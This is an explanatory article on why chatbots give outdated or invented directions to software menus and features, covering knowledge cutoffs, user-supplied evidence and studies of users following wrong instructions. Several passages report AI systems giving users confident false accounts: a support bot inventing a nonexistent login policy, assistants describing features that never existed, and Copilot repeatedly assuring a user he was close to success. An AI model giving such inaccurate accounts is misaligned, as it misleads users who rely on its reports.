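# When the user can see the system and the AI cannot: stale knowledge, user evidence and how a model should use it

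## What can the user see that the model cannot?

A large language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It produces text by predicting what comes next. People use it for many things, including technical questions such as how to change a phone setting, why a program will not start, or what to do about a folder of duplicate files. In an ordinary chat, the user can look at the phone, program or folder, but the model has only what it learned in training and what is in the conversation.

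### Training, context and the knowledge cutoff

During training, developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The weights come to hold facts as a side effect, according to *Parametric memory and context*, a lesson from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Knowledge from training, or parametric knowledge, is whatever a model can state without being shown it. It is broad but patchy, and Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* places the weak spots in obscure and recent subjects. Phone menus are an awkward case because many people write about them, but much of that writing describes menus that have since moved.

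Context is everything the model receives in the conversation: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, files, images, and the results of tools such as web search. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory, separate from the training data. The model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so a fact that arose last week, or a fact about one person's phone, can reach the model only through the context.

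The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. Some developers publish a single date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for one of its strongest models, gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model, the end of the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" up to which the model's knowledge is most complete. In April 2026 those dates were five months apart for two of the three models in its comparison table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. So the effective cutoff, the date that a model's knowledge of one subject reflects, can be more than a year before the official one.

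### A menu item that is not there

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to turn on iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The chatbot tells them to open Settings on the iPhone, tap Messages and turn on iMessage. The user looks and replies that Settings has no Messages item.

The model and the user are each right about a different version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. The iOS 16 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* gives exactly the path the model gave. In iOS 18, Apple moved the settings for all third-party apps, and for some of its own, into a new "Apps" section at the very bottom of the Settings screen (9to5Mac, 2024). The iOS 27 edition of the guide therefore gives the path as Settings, then Apps, then Messages.

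People run into this without a chatbot too. In *Can't find the Messages Settings* (2025), a post on Apple's support forum, an iPhone 13 owner who had found the new location complained that nearly all Google results still gave the old one. In *How do I find 'Messages' in Settings when it's not an option?* (2026), posted about twenty months after 9to5Mac described the redesign, another owner had instructions to open Messages in Settings, but the phone had no such option.

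### Three gaps behind the same reply

"There is no such item" is all the model hears in the phone-menu case, and the words fit at least three different situations.

The product may have changed after the model was trained. In June 2026, for example, 9to5Mac showed a rebuilt iOS 27 settings screen for AirPods, Apple's wireless earphones, that replaced a long list of separate switches with a set of menus. GPT-6 Astra's training data stops at the end of April, so it could hardly describe that screen. The Messages item is less clear-cut. A model whose data ended before the summer of 2024 could not have learned of the move, but a model with a 2026 cutoff was probably trained on both paths, with many examples of the old one, and may still give the old one.

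The missing fact may also be about the user's own device, which no training data covered. Google's *Check & update your Android version* notes that update schedules vary by device, manufacturer and carrier, so the version a phone runs depends partly on who made it and who provides its service. Elsewhere in its help pages, Google tells owners of customised Android versions to ask the manufacturer if the listed steps don't work. Better training does not solve this problem. Suppose a model has learned the current iPhone menus perfectly and gives someone with an iPhone 8 the new path through Apps. Apple's guides list that phone for iOS 16 but not for iOS 27. If it still runs iOS 16, the up-to-date answer is wrong, and the user will correctly report that Settings has no Apps section.

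The remaining possibility is that the model could have known the fact but guessed. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) watched 16 people without AI expertise attempt PowerPoint and Excel tasks with two assistants built on GPT-4. One participant wanted a shape to move in a rough zigzag. The assistant told the participant to open the motion paths window, scroll down and select the zigzag option, but the researchers report that the program had no such option. They class the answer as a hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in fact.

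The comparison of the two assistants suggests that the software's documentation contained much of the knowledge the model lacked. One assistant was plain GPT-4, and the other added relevant passages of the documentation to the context. An expert rated the second assistant's PowerPoint instructions 64.4% accurate on average, against 37.5% for plain GPT-4; for Excel, the figures were 65.7% and 45%. The second assistant also suggested improvements to users' questions, so the documentation may not explain the whole difference, but only five of the 16 participants used the suggestions. Even with the documentation, the assistant invented some features.

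How often a model guesses depends only partly on how much it knows. Anthropic (2026) holds that an honest model should admit when it does not know an answer, and tests its models on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up, marking each answer right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, and also slightly more wrong ones.

The three situations need different fixes. If the product has changed, the model needs current documentation. If the fact concerns one machine, somebody has to look at that machine. If the model is guessing, it should look up the answer or admit that it doesn't know. Anthropic has chosen admission for its own products, and does not rely on Claude's knowledge of the app's menus even though it built both. Its standing instructions tell Claude that it has no access to documentation, that details may have changed,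 and that it does not explain how to use the app.

### What the user can supply

User-held evidence means facts about a system that the user can observe and the model cannot, such as a version number, an error message or the contents of a screen. The table lists the forms in which this evidence reaches the model, from most to least direct.

| Form | In the phone-menu case |
|---|---|
| Pasted output or a file | The software version and model number, copied from the phone's About screen |
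| A screenshot | A picture of the Settings screen |
| A description of the screen | "It goes General, Accessibility, Camera. No Messages." |
| A recollection | "Messages used to be near the top" |
| A conclusion | "The update deleted it" |

Evidence from the user can be ranked by how directly it shows the model what the system displayed. Pasted text is the most direct because it is the machine's own output, though the user chose which part to paste. A screenshot is nearly as good, and many current models, including GPT-6 Astra, accept images. A description depends on what the user notices and can put into words. In the study by Khurana and colleagues, 11 of the 16 participants struggled to express what they wanted in the software's own terms. A description from memory is less direct still, because time has passed since the user saw the screen. A user's conclusion may include nothing that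 was on the screen. Directness alone doesn't determine how much weight evidence deserves, since a screenshot of the wrong screen is useless.

Real messages mix these forms. In June 2026 an iPhone owner posted in a thread on Apple's developer forum titled *Apple Intelligence*, the name of the company's set of AI features. The owner identifies the phone as an iPhone 15 Pro on a test release of iOS 27 and gives a model number, MV923CH/A. On the screen, the owner sees an ordinary Siri menu in Settings but no "Apple Intelligence & Siri" menu. The owner also remembers that the features were available on this phone when it belonged to their father, and hints at a conclusion by saying that everything disappeared "after switching to my account".

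### Observation and diagnosis

Users often combine an observation, which is what they see, and a diagnosis, which is what they conclude from it, in one sentence. In the phone-menu case, the user was right that there was no Messages item but wrong that the update had deleted it, because the update had moved it. A model that accepts or rejects such a sentence whole will get half of it wrong.

Helpers also mix them up, and their directions can work even when their explanation is wrong. In *Safari missing from iPhone 12 Settings*, SSL-ADT (2026) asked where the settings for Apple's web browser had gone. A reply pointed to the Apps section and attributed the move to the recent iOS 26 update. The directions match the redesign, but the dating is doubtful because the Apps section arrived with iOS 18. If SSL-ADT's phone had skipped iOS 18, the reply was right about that phone.

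Users' observations have limits too. A model cannot tell from "I can't find it" alone whether an item exists, because the user may have looked in the wrong place. In *Cannot find 'chat' in iPhone settings*, APUMAH (2025) could not find an item, and the first helper asked which app's settings APUMAH wanted and whether the screen was the iPhone's Settings app or another app's settings page. Participants in the study by Khurana and colleagues had trouble finding options whether the assistant's instructions were wrong or correct. Ten of the 16 could not match wrong instructions to the program's menus. When the instructions were correct, six of the 16 came up with theories about why they had trouble, such as that the assistant had not allowed for their version of the software, and some blamed their own inexperience.

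### What a glance settles

Even so, the user can check an answer against the current screen, which training does not enable the model to do. A user with the right screen open can refute a specific claim such as "Settings has a Messages item" in a second or two. The wording of the answer would not have revealed the error. The doubtful zigzag step was in a numbered list and read just like the ordinary steps around it. But the user has to treat what they see as evidence against the answer, and only three of the 16 participants recognised that the assistant does not always state facts. The participant who searched for the zigzag option took responsibility for making the instructions work.

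The user can also see at a glance a fact that changes the whole inquiry. Apple Intelligence does not currently work on devices bought in mainland China, according to Apple's list of requirements, and 9to5Mac explains that users can check for such a device by opening Settings, then General, then About, and reading the model number. The writer on the developer forum had already looked up the model number, which may be the decisive fact, and included it near the end of the post without comment. One reply pointed out the letters CH/A and said that such phones cannot turn the features on in mainland China.

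The explanation about China is only a possibility, because seeing the screen did not reveal the cause. Other replies to the same post gave different explanations. One person thought that iOS 27 no longer had a separate Apple Intelligence menu for anyone, and that the features would appear once the phone had finished downloading the necessary files. Another advised checking that Siri's language matched the phone's, which Apple does require. The people who offered these explanations all accepted the writer's observation. The explanation about China is hard to reconcile with the memory of the features on the father's phone, and nobody in the thread resolves the conflict.

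Occasionally the screen shows the user part of the cause. Windows can display a note that an organisation hides or manages some settings. According to a University of Illinois help page on Microsoft 365, this happens when people leave a box ticked while signing in to a Microsoft application with a university account. A student who sees the note learns who is responsible, but probably not that a ticked box caused it.

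In many support cases, the user cannot see the cause of the problem. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test for AI customer-service agents, describes support as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which several parties act in one changing world and each sees only part of it. In the telephone-company version, the agent has tools for the company's customer records, and the customer, played by another language model, has tools for the phone. Each sees only the results of its own tools and the other's messages, so the agent has to ask whether airplane mode is on. A customer who writes "I cannot use mobile data" can check the phone for airplane mode, but only the agent can check the records to see whether the company has enabled roaming on the line.

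## Why does a model's picture of a product go out of date?

Products keep changing after a developer stops collecting training data, but the model's weights don't change with them. The model's knowledge of a product is therefore out of date at release and becomes more so over time. It may even have been out of date at the cutoff, because much of the training text was already old.

### From the cutoff to the last day of use

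Developers need several months after a model's knowledge cutoff to train and test it. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial knowledge, lists models' release dates beside their published cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, four months after its cutoff. The gap was just under five months for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it was five months, or nineteen in the domains where its knowledge may stop at January 2025.

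People then use the model for a year or more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 9 June 2027, when the model will be sixteen months behind. Amazon plans to sell access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra until at least 8 September 2027, also sixteen months after its cutoff. Some models last much longer. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists both Fable 5 and Claude Opus 3, whose data ends in August 2023. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the version of ChatGPT that Wired tested in January 2026 had a September 2024 cutoff, and that ChatGPT does not always search the web for newer information.

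A newer model doesn't always have more recent knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026, the same month Anthropic gives for the next version, Fable 5.2. Some developers don't publish a cutoff. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, had to use an outside estimate of December 2024 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

### Counting the missed releases

Suppose a program gets an update every six weeks, including one on 1 January 2026, the day a model's training data ends. If the developer releases the model eight months later, on 1 September, the model is already five updates behind. After a year of use, it is 14 updates behind. Over that year, it is between nine and ten updates behind on average.

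The table applies the same six-week cycle to four real models. The count starts at each model's training cutoff, or on the last day of the cutoff month if the developer gives only a month. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it ends on the day Anthropic released the next Haiku model. For the others, it ends on the earliest date Anthropic or Amazon may withdraw the model.

| Model | Published cutoff | Release | Updates missed at release | End of count | Updates missed by then |
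|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 5 | 7 October 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 3 | 9 June 2027 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 3 | 8 September 2027 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 1 | 1 September 2027 | 10 |

Haiku 4.5 comes close to the invented case. Its training data runs to July 2025, but Anthropic considers its knowledge reliable only to February 2025.

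These update counts don't measure how many answers are wrong. Most updates probably leave most menus unchanged, while a single redesign, such as the one in iOS 18, can make the directions to dozens of settings outdated at once.

### Old text outnumbers new text

The count also relies on the model's knowledge of the product being current as of the cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's knowledge of a resource can be years older than that. The paper introduced the term "effective cutoff" and estimated it by finding which dated version of a resource, such as Wikipedia, best matches the model's knowledge.

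For Wikipedia, they collected about 5,000 of the most-edited pages in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Ai2, the institute behind one of the models, explains perplexity as how "surprised" a model is by a text. For a passage of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

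where p is the probability the model gave to each token, given the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as unsure as if it had to pick from ten equally likely tokens every time. Cheng and colleagues averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

Three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's own copy. RedPajamas was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

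Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why, and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajamas' data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose 2023 collection still contained Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers, so old text could appear many times.

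The number of copies seems to matter more than whether the newest version is in the training data. The Pile's makers deliberately included its Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on the Pile without the repeats, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

The same thing should happen with product menus, though Cheng and colleagues did not study them. Suppose a menu stays the same for five years, the company redesigns it six months before a model's cutoff, and people publish 100 guides to it every month throughout. The training data could then hold 6,000 guides to the old menu and 600 to the new one.

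*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether models that have learned a new fact still give the old one, using Vietnam's July 2025 reform, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. At least 20 of the 67 models had learned of the reform, meaning that they could usually name the new province when the question mentioned the reform. When asked just which province an old address was in, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did so about half the time, while the seven older or smaller Claude models that had learned of the reform did so at most 10% of the time.

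One objection is that a question containing an old address prompts an old answer. That seems to explain part of the result for Opus 5.5, which mostly put the new province first when the question used a ward name from after the reform. It doesn't explain the result for DeepSeek's model, which still gave the old province 82% of the time when the ward name had existed both before and after the reform. Phan and Nguyen suggest that older text dominates the training data, but they did not examine the data.

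### Measurements on newer models

The perplexity method needs the probability of every token in a text, which is hard to get for most commercial models. Later researchers instead asked models about dated facts and looked for where the answers get worse.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. xAI's Grok-4 did worse on events from late 2024 onward, in line with its published cutoff of November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did worse on events from September 2023 onward, although OpenAI puts its cutoff in mid-2024. Claude Sonnet 4's results dropped twice, first for events in February 2023 and then for events in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer may have added only selected data from the period between these dates. However, at least eleven models from nine companies have their first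 drop within the same eight days of February 2023, so the questions may have become harder at that point.

Li and colleagues guarded against this problem by giving the same questions to four older models, which scored close to chance. Their test has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. For each model, they fitted a curve that starts at a high level, declines and then settles at a low level. They took the month when the curve reaches the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge. For Claude Haiku 5.5, that month is June 2026, which matches the published cutoff, but the decline starts in October 2025. The model therefore knows less about the last eight months before its cutoff than about earlier months. That makes sense if people keep writing about an event for months or years after it happens.

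The published cutoff can also be too early. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both reach the low level in June 2026, two and four months after their cutoffs, respectively. Li and colleagues do not explain this, but OpenAI may have used some newer text in the later stages of training.

How recent a model's knowledge is also depends on the subject. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B about American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Using news questions, Pęzik and colleagues found the last drop for the same model in September 2023, while Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. Even within finance, Li and colleagues' boundaries for Haiku 5.5 range from March 2026 for market movements to August 2026 for economic policy.

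None of these tests covers software menus, so the effective cutoff for a particular app is usually unknown, even though it can greatly change the number of updates a model has missed. If the effective cutoff for the program in the worked example were 1 July 2025, six months before the published cutoff, the model would have missed ten updates by the time it was released and 19 a year later.

### How versions blur together

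Tutorial writers describe the screen in front of them and often don't say which version it shows. Forum answers usually have the same problem, and some name the wrong version, as the reply that said iOS 26 introduced the Apps section probably did. A model trained on thousands of such pages can learn that several paths to a setting are likely without learning which path goes with which version.

The mixture is easy to see in code because each function has an exact name. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares five completions of the same piece of Python. One uses torch.norm, a deprecated API in the PyTorch library, and another uses its replacement, torch.linalg.norm. Liu and colleagues trace the old calls to training data that mixes code written for different versions of a library. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated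 Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) found GPT and Llama models recommending components whose makers had deprecated or removed them.

A single answer can also mix versions, because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose a redesign changed three steps of a procedure, and 70% of the training text describes the old version. If the model picked each step separately in that proportion, all three would come from the same version in only 37% of answers (0.7³ + 0.3³). The other 63% would combine steps from both versions and might work in neither.

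Real models should do better than this, since each step they write influences the next. But the earlier steps help only if they differ between versions. For example, both the old and new paths to the iPhone's Messages settings start with "Open Settings".

### Nothing marks a fact as expired

When a company moves a menu, the old guides stay online, and nothing in the model's weights marks what it learned from them as out of date. The model could still work out that its knowledge of the menu is probably old, but it would need today's date and the approximate date when its knowledge ends.

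Models report the limits of their knowledge inaccurately. When asked for its cutoff, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured. GPT-5 answered 76% of Qian and colleagues' questions correctly but said it knew the answer to only 38%. Llama-3.3-70B instead claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023, well past the date at which its accuracy fell to chance.

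A model's knowledge may not have a single end date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested two small models on 18 facts that change regularly. Some answers were current as of the models' cutoff and others were years older.

A model can only get today's date from its context. Some developers build the date into the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds every conversation. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes five model families whose templates include both the date and the knowledge cutoff. When Phan and Nguyen removed the date and cutoff from the template of Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the share of old addresses for which the model gave only the new province fell from 55% to 9%.

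For most models, though, the date alone was not enough. When Phan and Nguyen put it in the standing instructions and turned off step-by-step reasoning, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68% of their answers. Beginning the question with "as of" and the month and year worked better. When the question began this way and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

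However, giving a model the date doesn't show it which facts have changed, and it causes problems with some models. Llama models sometimes questioned the date or refused to answer. When the question included the date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 moved some wards into a neighbouring province, even though the reform hadn't changed which province those wards were in.

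## What happens when a model describes menus and features that are not there?

Old training text explains why a model gives directions that used to work, but not why it can write equally fluent directions to a menu item that the program never had. In both cases, the user looks for the item, doesn't find it, and has to decide whether the fault lies with the model, the program or themselves.

### How users handle wrong directions

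The experiment that produced the zigzag example also measured how far people got with the assistants' directions. Khurana and colleagues had 16 participants each attempt four tasks, two with each assistant. One PowerPoint task was to build an animated project timeline, and one Excel task was to analyse sales by income using linear regression. The researchers worked out the best sequence of steps for each task, scored the assistants' instructions against it, and counted how many of the steps each participant completed.

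| Average score | Plain GPT-4 | GPT-4 with documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of instructions, PowerPoint | 37.5% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy of instructions, Excel | 45% | 65.7% |
| Share of task completed, PowerPoint | 35% | 45% |
| Share of task completed, Excel | 40% | 55% |

Nobody finished a task with either assistant. The documentation made the instructions much more accurate, but participants got only 10 to 15 percentage points further through the tasks with it, and that gain may be due to chance. If the documentation made no difference to completion, a gap at least this large would turn up 28% of the time for PowerPoint and 7% of the time for Excel. With only 16 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of this size.

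The gain was small partly because people had trouble following even correct instructions. One participant wanted screenshots showing where to look. It was also small because people often couldn't tell good instructions from bad ones. Half of them rated plain GPT-4's PowerPoint help as accurate.

For PowerPoint, 14 of the 16 participants trusted the assistant that had documentation, while only four trusted plain GPT-4 and nine came to doubt it at some point. But few considered that an option the assistant named might not exist. The participant who searched for the zigzag option noticed that it "was not there in my application", but still told the researchers, "I [will] doubt myself before doubting AI."

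People react much the same way to advice written by other people. van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, gave 28 people in the Netherlands official security advice and asked them to apply it to smart-home devices, such as a plug and a camera. One piece of advice was to change the default password, but the researchers could not find the kind of password it described on any of the six devices. Although they warned participants that some settings might not apply, nobody in 168 sessions concluded that what they were looking for might be absent, and half the participants blamed themselves.

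Many participants also settled for the nearest match. In 50 of the 84 password sessions, the participant found the password for the manufacturer's online account rather than the one in the advice. In 49 of those sessions, the participant concluded that they had followed the advice. These sessions took a little over three minutes on average, compared with almost ten minutes when the participant found no password setting. The same could happen with a chatbot. If it sends a user to a privacy setting that doesn't exist, the user may switch on something with a similar name and report success, and the model will have no sign that anything went wrong.

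### Evidence on newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far better. The later studies of software help don't count invented menu items, but several measure something similar.

In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) tested two assistants with 20 people in Google Sheets and in Figma, a design program that none of them had used. One assistant tried to do the whole task itself. The other gave step-by-step guidance based on documentation and web searches, added pictures of the controls, and offered to do the trivial steps. With the guidance, 11 of the 20 finished the Sheets tasks and six finished the Figma tasks. Nobody finished with the fully automatic assistant. Participants made 89 trial-and-error attempts with the guidance, compared with 192 with the automatic assistant.

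Those results are better than the PowerPoint and Excel experiment's, and the pictures may be one reason. But the tasks and programs were different, and no group received the same guidance as text alone. Some participants also struggled to match the pictures to the screen.

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of more recent models' answers. They took 270 questions that real users had asked chatbots and put each one to five models ten times. GPT-5.5 gave good enough answers to 98% of the questions, and Llama 4 Scout, which anyone can download, to 47%. The commercial models could search the web, as they do by default. Even these models sometimes contradicted themselves between runs, so two people with the same question could get conflicting advice.

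The 98% doesn't show that the directions worked. Kim and colleagues had three of the five models, including GPT-5.5, grade all the answers against checklists of what a correct answer should include, then averaged the three scores. The three models also graded their own answers. Nobody tried the steps on a device, so an answer could cover every point on the checklist and still send the user to a menu that their phone doesn't have.

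In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, a program that operates a computer for its user, on a real computer. For three weeks, eight blind people gave it commands in 12 applications, including Word and Excel. The agent ran on GPT-5, which received a screenshot and a list of the controls on the screen. GPT-5 fully carried out 52.5% of the 1,258 commands.

Of the 597 commands that GPT-5 did not complete, 147 (about 12% of all commands) involved an action that the screen did not support, such as using a control with an invented name. The share of invented controls is lower, because the category also includes clicks that missed the right spot. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, which may make fewer such errors. But GPT-5 could see the screen, while a chatbot working from memory has nothing to check its directions against.

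### Features that existed only in the answers

Some of the best-documented inventions come from software makers, who know what their own products have never done.

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Adrian Holovaty (2025) describes finding uploaded screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the site's error logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters. Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and it told him to import tablature into Soundslice to hear it played.

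Soundslice had never supported tablature. It had never advertised the feature either, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, so an outdated page is an unlikely source for ChatGPT's claim that the feature existed. Holovaty writes of a steady stream of new users who had received the false information, so ChatGPT was making the mistake repeatedly. The company considered posting disclaimers but decided to build the feature.

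*Support is wild in an age of AI*, a May 2026 Successful Software post by the developer Andy Brice, describes a feature request supported by a screenshot that the customer said came from ChatGPT. The customer asked Brice to bring back time zone conversion in Easy Data Transform, his program for reworking tables of data, saying that version 1 had offered it. The screenshot had "Easy Data Transform v1.11.2" in the title bar, but it did not show Brice's software, which had never converted time zones. Brice suspected that somebody was selling another product under the same name, and he learned about ChatGPT only when he asked where the customer had got the program.

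The picture looked convincing partly because some of the menus and functions in it were real. If this customer had uploaded it to another chatbot, it would have looked like proof that a nonexistent feature was real.

Brice also asked Microsoft's Copilot how to use his program for one-hot encoding, which turns a column of categories into several columns of zeros and ones. Copilot's summary listed four functions for the program, but three of them did not exist.

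All these invented features were reasonable for such programs to offer. A site for playing music could well accept tablature, and a data program could well convert time zones. The models may have filled gaps in their knowledge with what similar products usually have, although neither Holovaty nor Brice could see how the answers arose. Brice has since added both time zone conversion and one-hot encoding, so an answer describing either feature may now be right, though it was wrong when the customer wrote.

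### Assistants that misdescribe their own product

Building an assistant into a program doesn't let it see the program's menus, and the model behind it learned from much the same text as any other model. Kunkel and Doosthosseini (2026), in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future*, point out that the model usually receives only the current conversation and the developer's standing instructions, not the settings, the list of features or the user's other conversations. They propose giving the assistant a structured description of the application, with permissions that limit what it can read and change, and have built a prototype for a chat program called Chat AI.

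In October 2025, Tiernan Ray of ZDNET asked OpenAI's support bot about the ChatGPT app freezing when he resized its window on an iPad. After some routine suggestions, the bot told him to report the bug through an option in the app's account or help menu. The app had no such option. Its "Report" command was for flagging harmful content in a conversation.

When Ray pointed this out, the bot agreed. He then wrote to OpenAI support, where automated replies sent him to the same nonexistent option before admitting that it didn't exist. A human spokesperson confirmed that the app had no dedicated way to report bugs. Most software has one, as Ray notes, which may be why the bot said this app did too. When he tested the bot again later, it immediately told him that he could not report a bug in the app. Ray doesn't know what changed, but someone at OpenAI may have corrected the information given to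 the bot.

A complaint about Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, is less clear. *AI provides inaccurate information about Cursor itself* (2025), a post on Cursor's user forum, lists several errors by the program's assistant. The assistant gave 22 December as the release date of version 2.3, while the user's copy was version 2.2.44. It also gave the path Settings, then Models, which the user says did not exist as described.

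Other people on the forum replied that the path worked, and that version 2.3 was real but Cursor was releasing it gradually. The writer's own post also gives "Settings > Models" as the place to see the full list of models. The assistant may have described the product correctly, but not the copy this user had. A reply apparently from Cursor's staff blamed the models' knowledge cutoffs, but that doesn't explain how the assistant could name a release that was only five days old. It had probably looked up the release without checking which version the user was running.

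Support bots can invent rules as well as menus. When some Cursor users were logged out, a bot that signed its emails "Sam" told them this was expected under a new login policy. Fortune reports that there was no such policy and the company's cofounder Michael Truell later apologised. These users could not have discovered the error by looking at the screen, as they could have with a missing menu item.

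### Telling an outdated path from an invented one

An outdated menu path was correct for some earlier version, so it should have left traces, whereas an invented menu or feature should appear, if at all, only in other AI-written answers.

| Where to check | Outdated path | Invented item |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own search box | Often finds the item in its new place | Finds nothing, or something with a similar name |
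| Older manuals and tutorials | Show the path | Don't mention the item |
| Release notes | May mention the move or removal | Don't mention the item |
| An older version of the program | Has the item | Doesn't have it |

The search box is the quickest of these checks, but it can't find a feature that the maker has removed. Old manuals are a better test, though not a conclusive one, because they leave things out. The best authority is somebody who knows every version, as Brice does. His customer's message looked like a clear case of outdated knowledge because it included an old version number and a request to restore a supposedly lost feature. Only the developer could say that the feature had never existed.

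Even researchers' examples can be hard to classify. Khurana and colleagues describe the zigzag option as nonexistent, and the participant did not find it. But PowerPoint has several editions, and if one of them offers a zigzag path, the model described a different edition rather than inventing the option.

Some wrong directions give the wrong location for a real feature, so they are neither outdated nor wholly invented. In an example from Kodandaram and colleagues, the model was asked to protect a Word document with a password. It looked for the Protect Document command on the Home tab, but the correct path went through the Review tab. A user who searches for the command by name may well find it.

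They contrast such errors with those in which a model follows a familiar procedure regardless of what the screen shows. Asked to insert a comment in Word, the model followed the path in Microsoft's documentation, through the Review tab, although the option was available under Home. Errors of this type appeared in 102 (17.1%) of the commands that GPT-5 did not complete. The category also includes errors other than outdated paths, such as applying a Word procedure in OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program.

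*HalluClear* (2026), a system for classifying the errors of agents that work from screenshots, makes a similar distinction. It separates interface elements that the agent fabricates from confident errors that come from missing knowledge. The distinction matters because current documentation corrects an outdated path but contains no path for an invented feature. The model has to infer from that omission that the feature probably doesn't exist.

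### When the model guesses again

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the File menu has no "Export to calendar" item. The chatbot apologises and suggests the Tools menu. The user reports that it isn't there either, and the chatbot suggests right-clicking on the document. Each reply from the user rules out one location but doesn't describe what is on the screen, and neither of them questions whether the program can export to a calendar at all.

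The chatbot's apology doesn't make its next answer more reliable, because the user's correction rules out only one guess and the next comes from the same imperfect knowledge. The earlier answers also remain in the context, where they may reinforce the assumption that the feature exists. Kunkel and Doosthosseini cite Laban and colleagues, who found that models do worse over several turns than in a single one, often because they commit to an assumption early and fail to recover.

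Repeated failures are themselves evidence that the feature doesn't exist. Suppose there is at first an 80% chance that the program has the feature, and that each guess would find an existing feature half the time. After n failed guesses, the chance that the feature exists is

0.8 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a feature exists and, if it does, each guess at its location has a 50% chance of being right. The first guess then has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the feature exists falls to 67%, then to 50% after a second failure and 33% after a third, so a fourth guess has only about a 17% chance of success. These numbers are made up, and each failure is weaker evidence if the user tends to overlook items that are there. A model also shouldn't conclude too quickly that the feature doesn't exist, because it may then deny something real. But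 after two or three failures, it makes more sense to check the documentation or ask what is on the screen than to guess again.

Several people have described getting stuck in such a loop. In Khurana and colleagues' experiment, one participant never managed to start the task in the program, despite several rounds of clarification with plain GPT-4. The user who complained about Cursor counted eight rounds and an hour lost over the disputed settings path. In a comment on Brice's post, Simon Kravis describes using Copilot to package a program for Microsoft's app store. Copilot kept telling him how close he was, but each suggestion replaced one error with another. After he had tried them all, it advised him to switch to an older version of his development software. He succeeded after days of experimenting.

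It is not known how common the loop is. The evidence for it is anecdotal, and people who lose an hour to it are more likely to write about it than people who get a correct second answer. The nearest measurement comes from Kodandaram and colleagues' study of the agent that blind users tried. Among the 431 commands that GPT-5 only partly completed, 17.6% involved stopping too early, carrying on to no effect or repeating the same action. In one case, the agent created the new Excel sheet that the user wanted and then kept adding more. But the 17.6% combines several faults, and the agent was operating the computer directly, with no user telling it that an item was missing.

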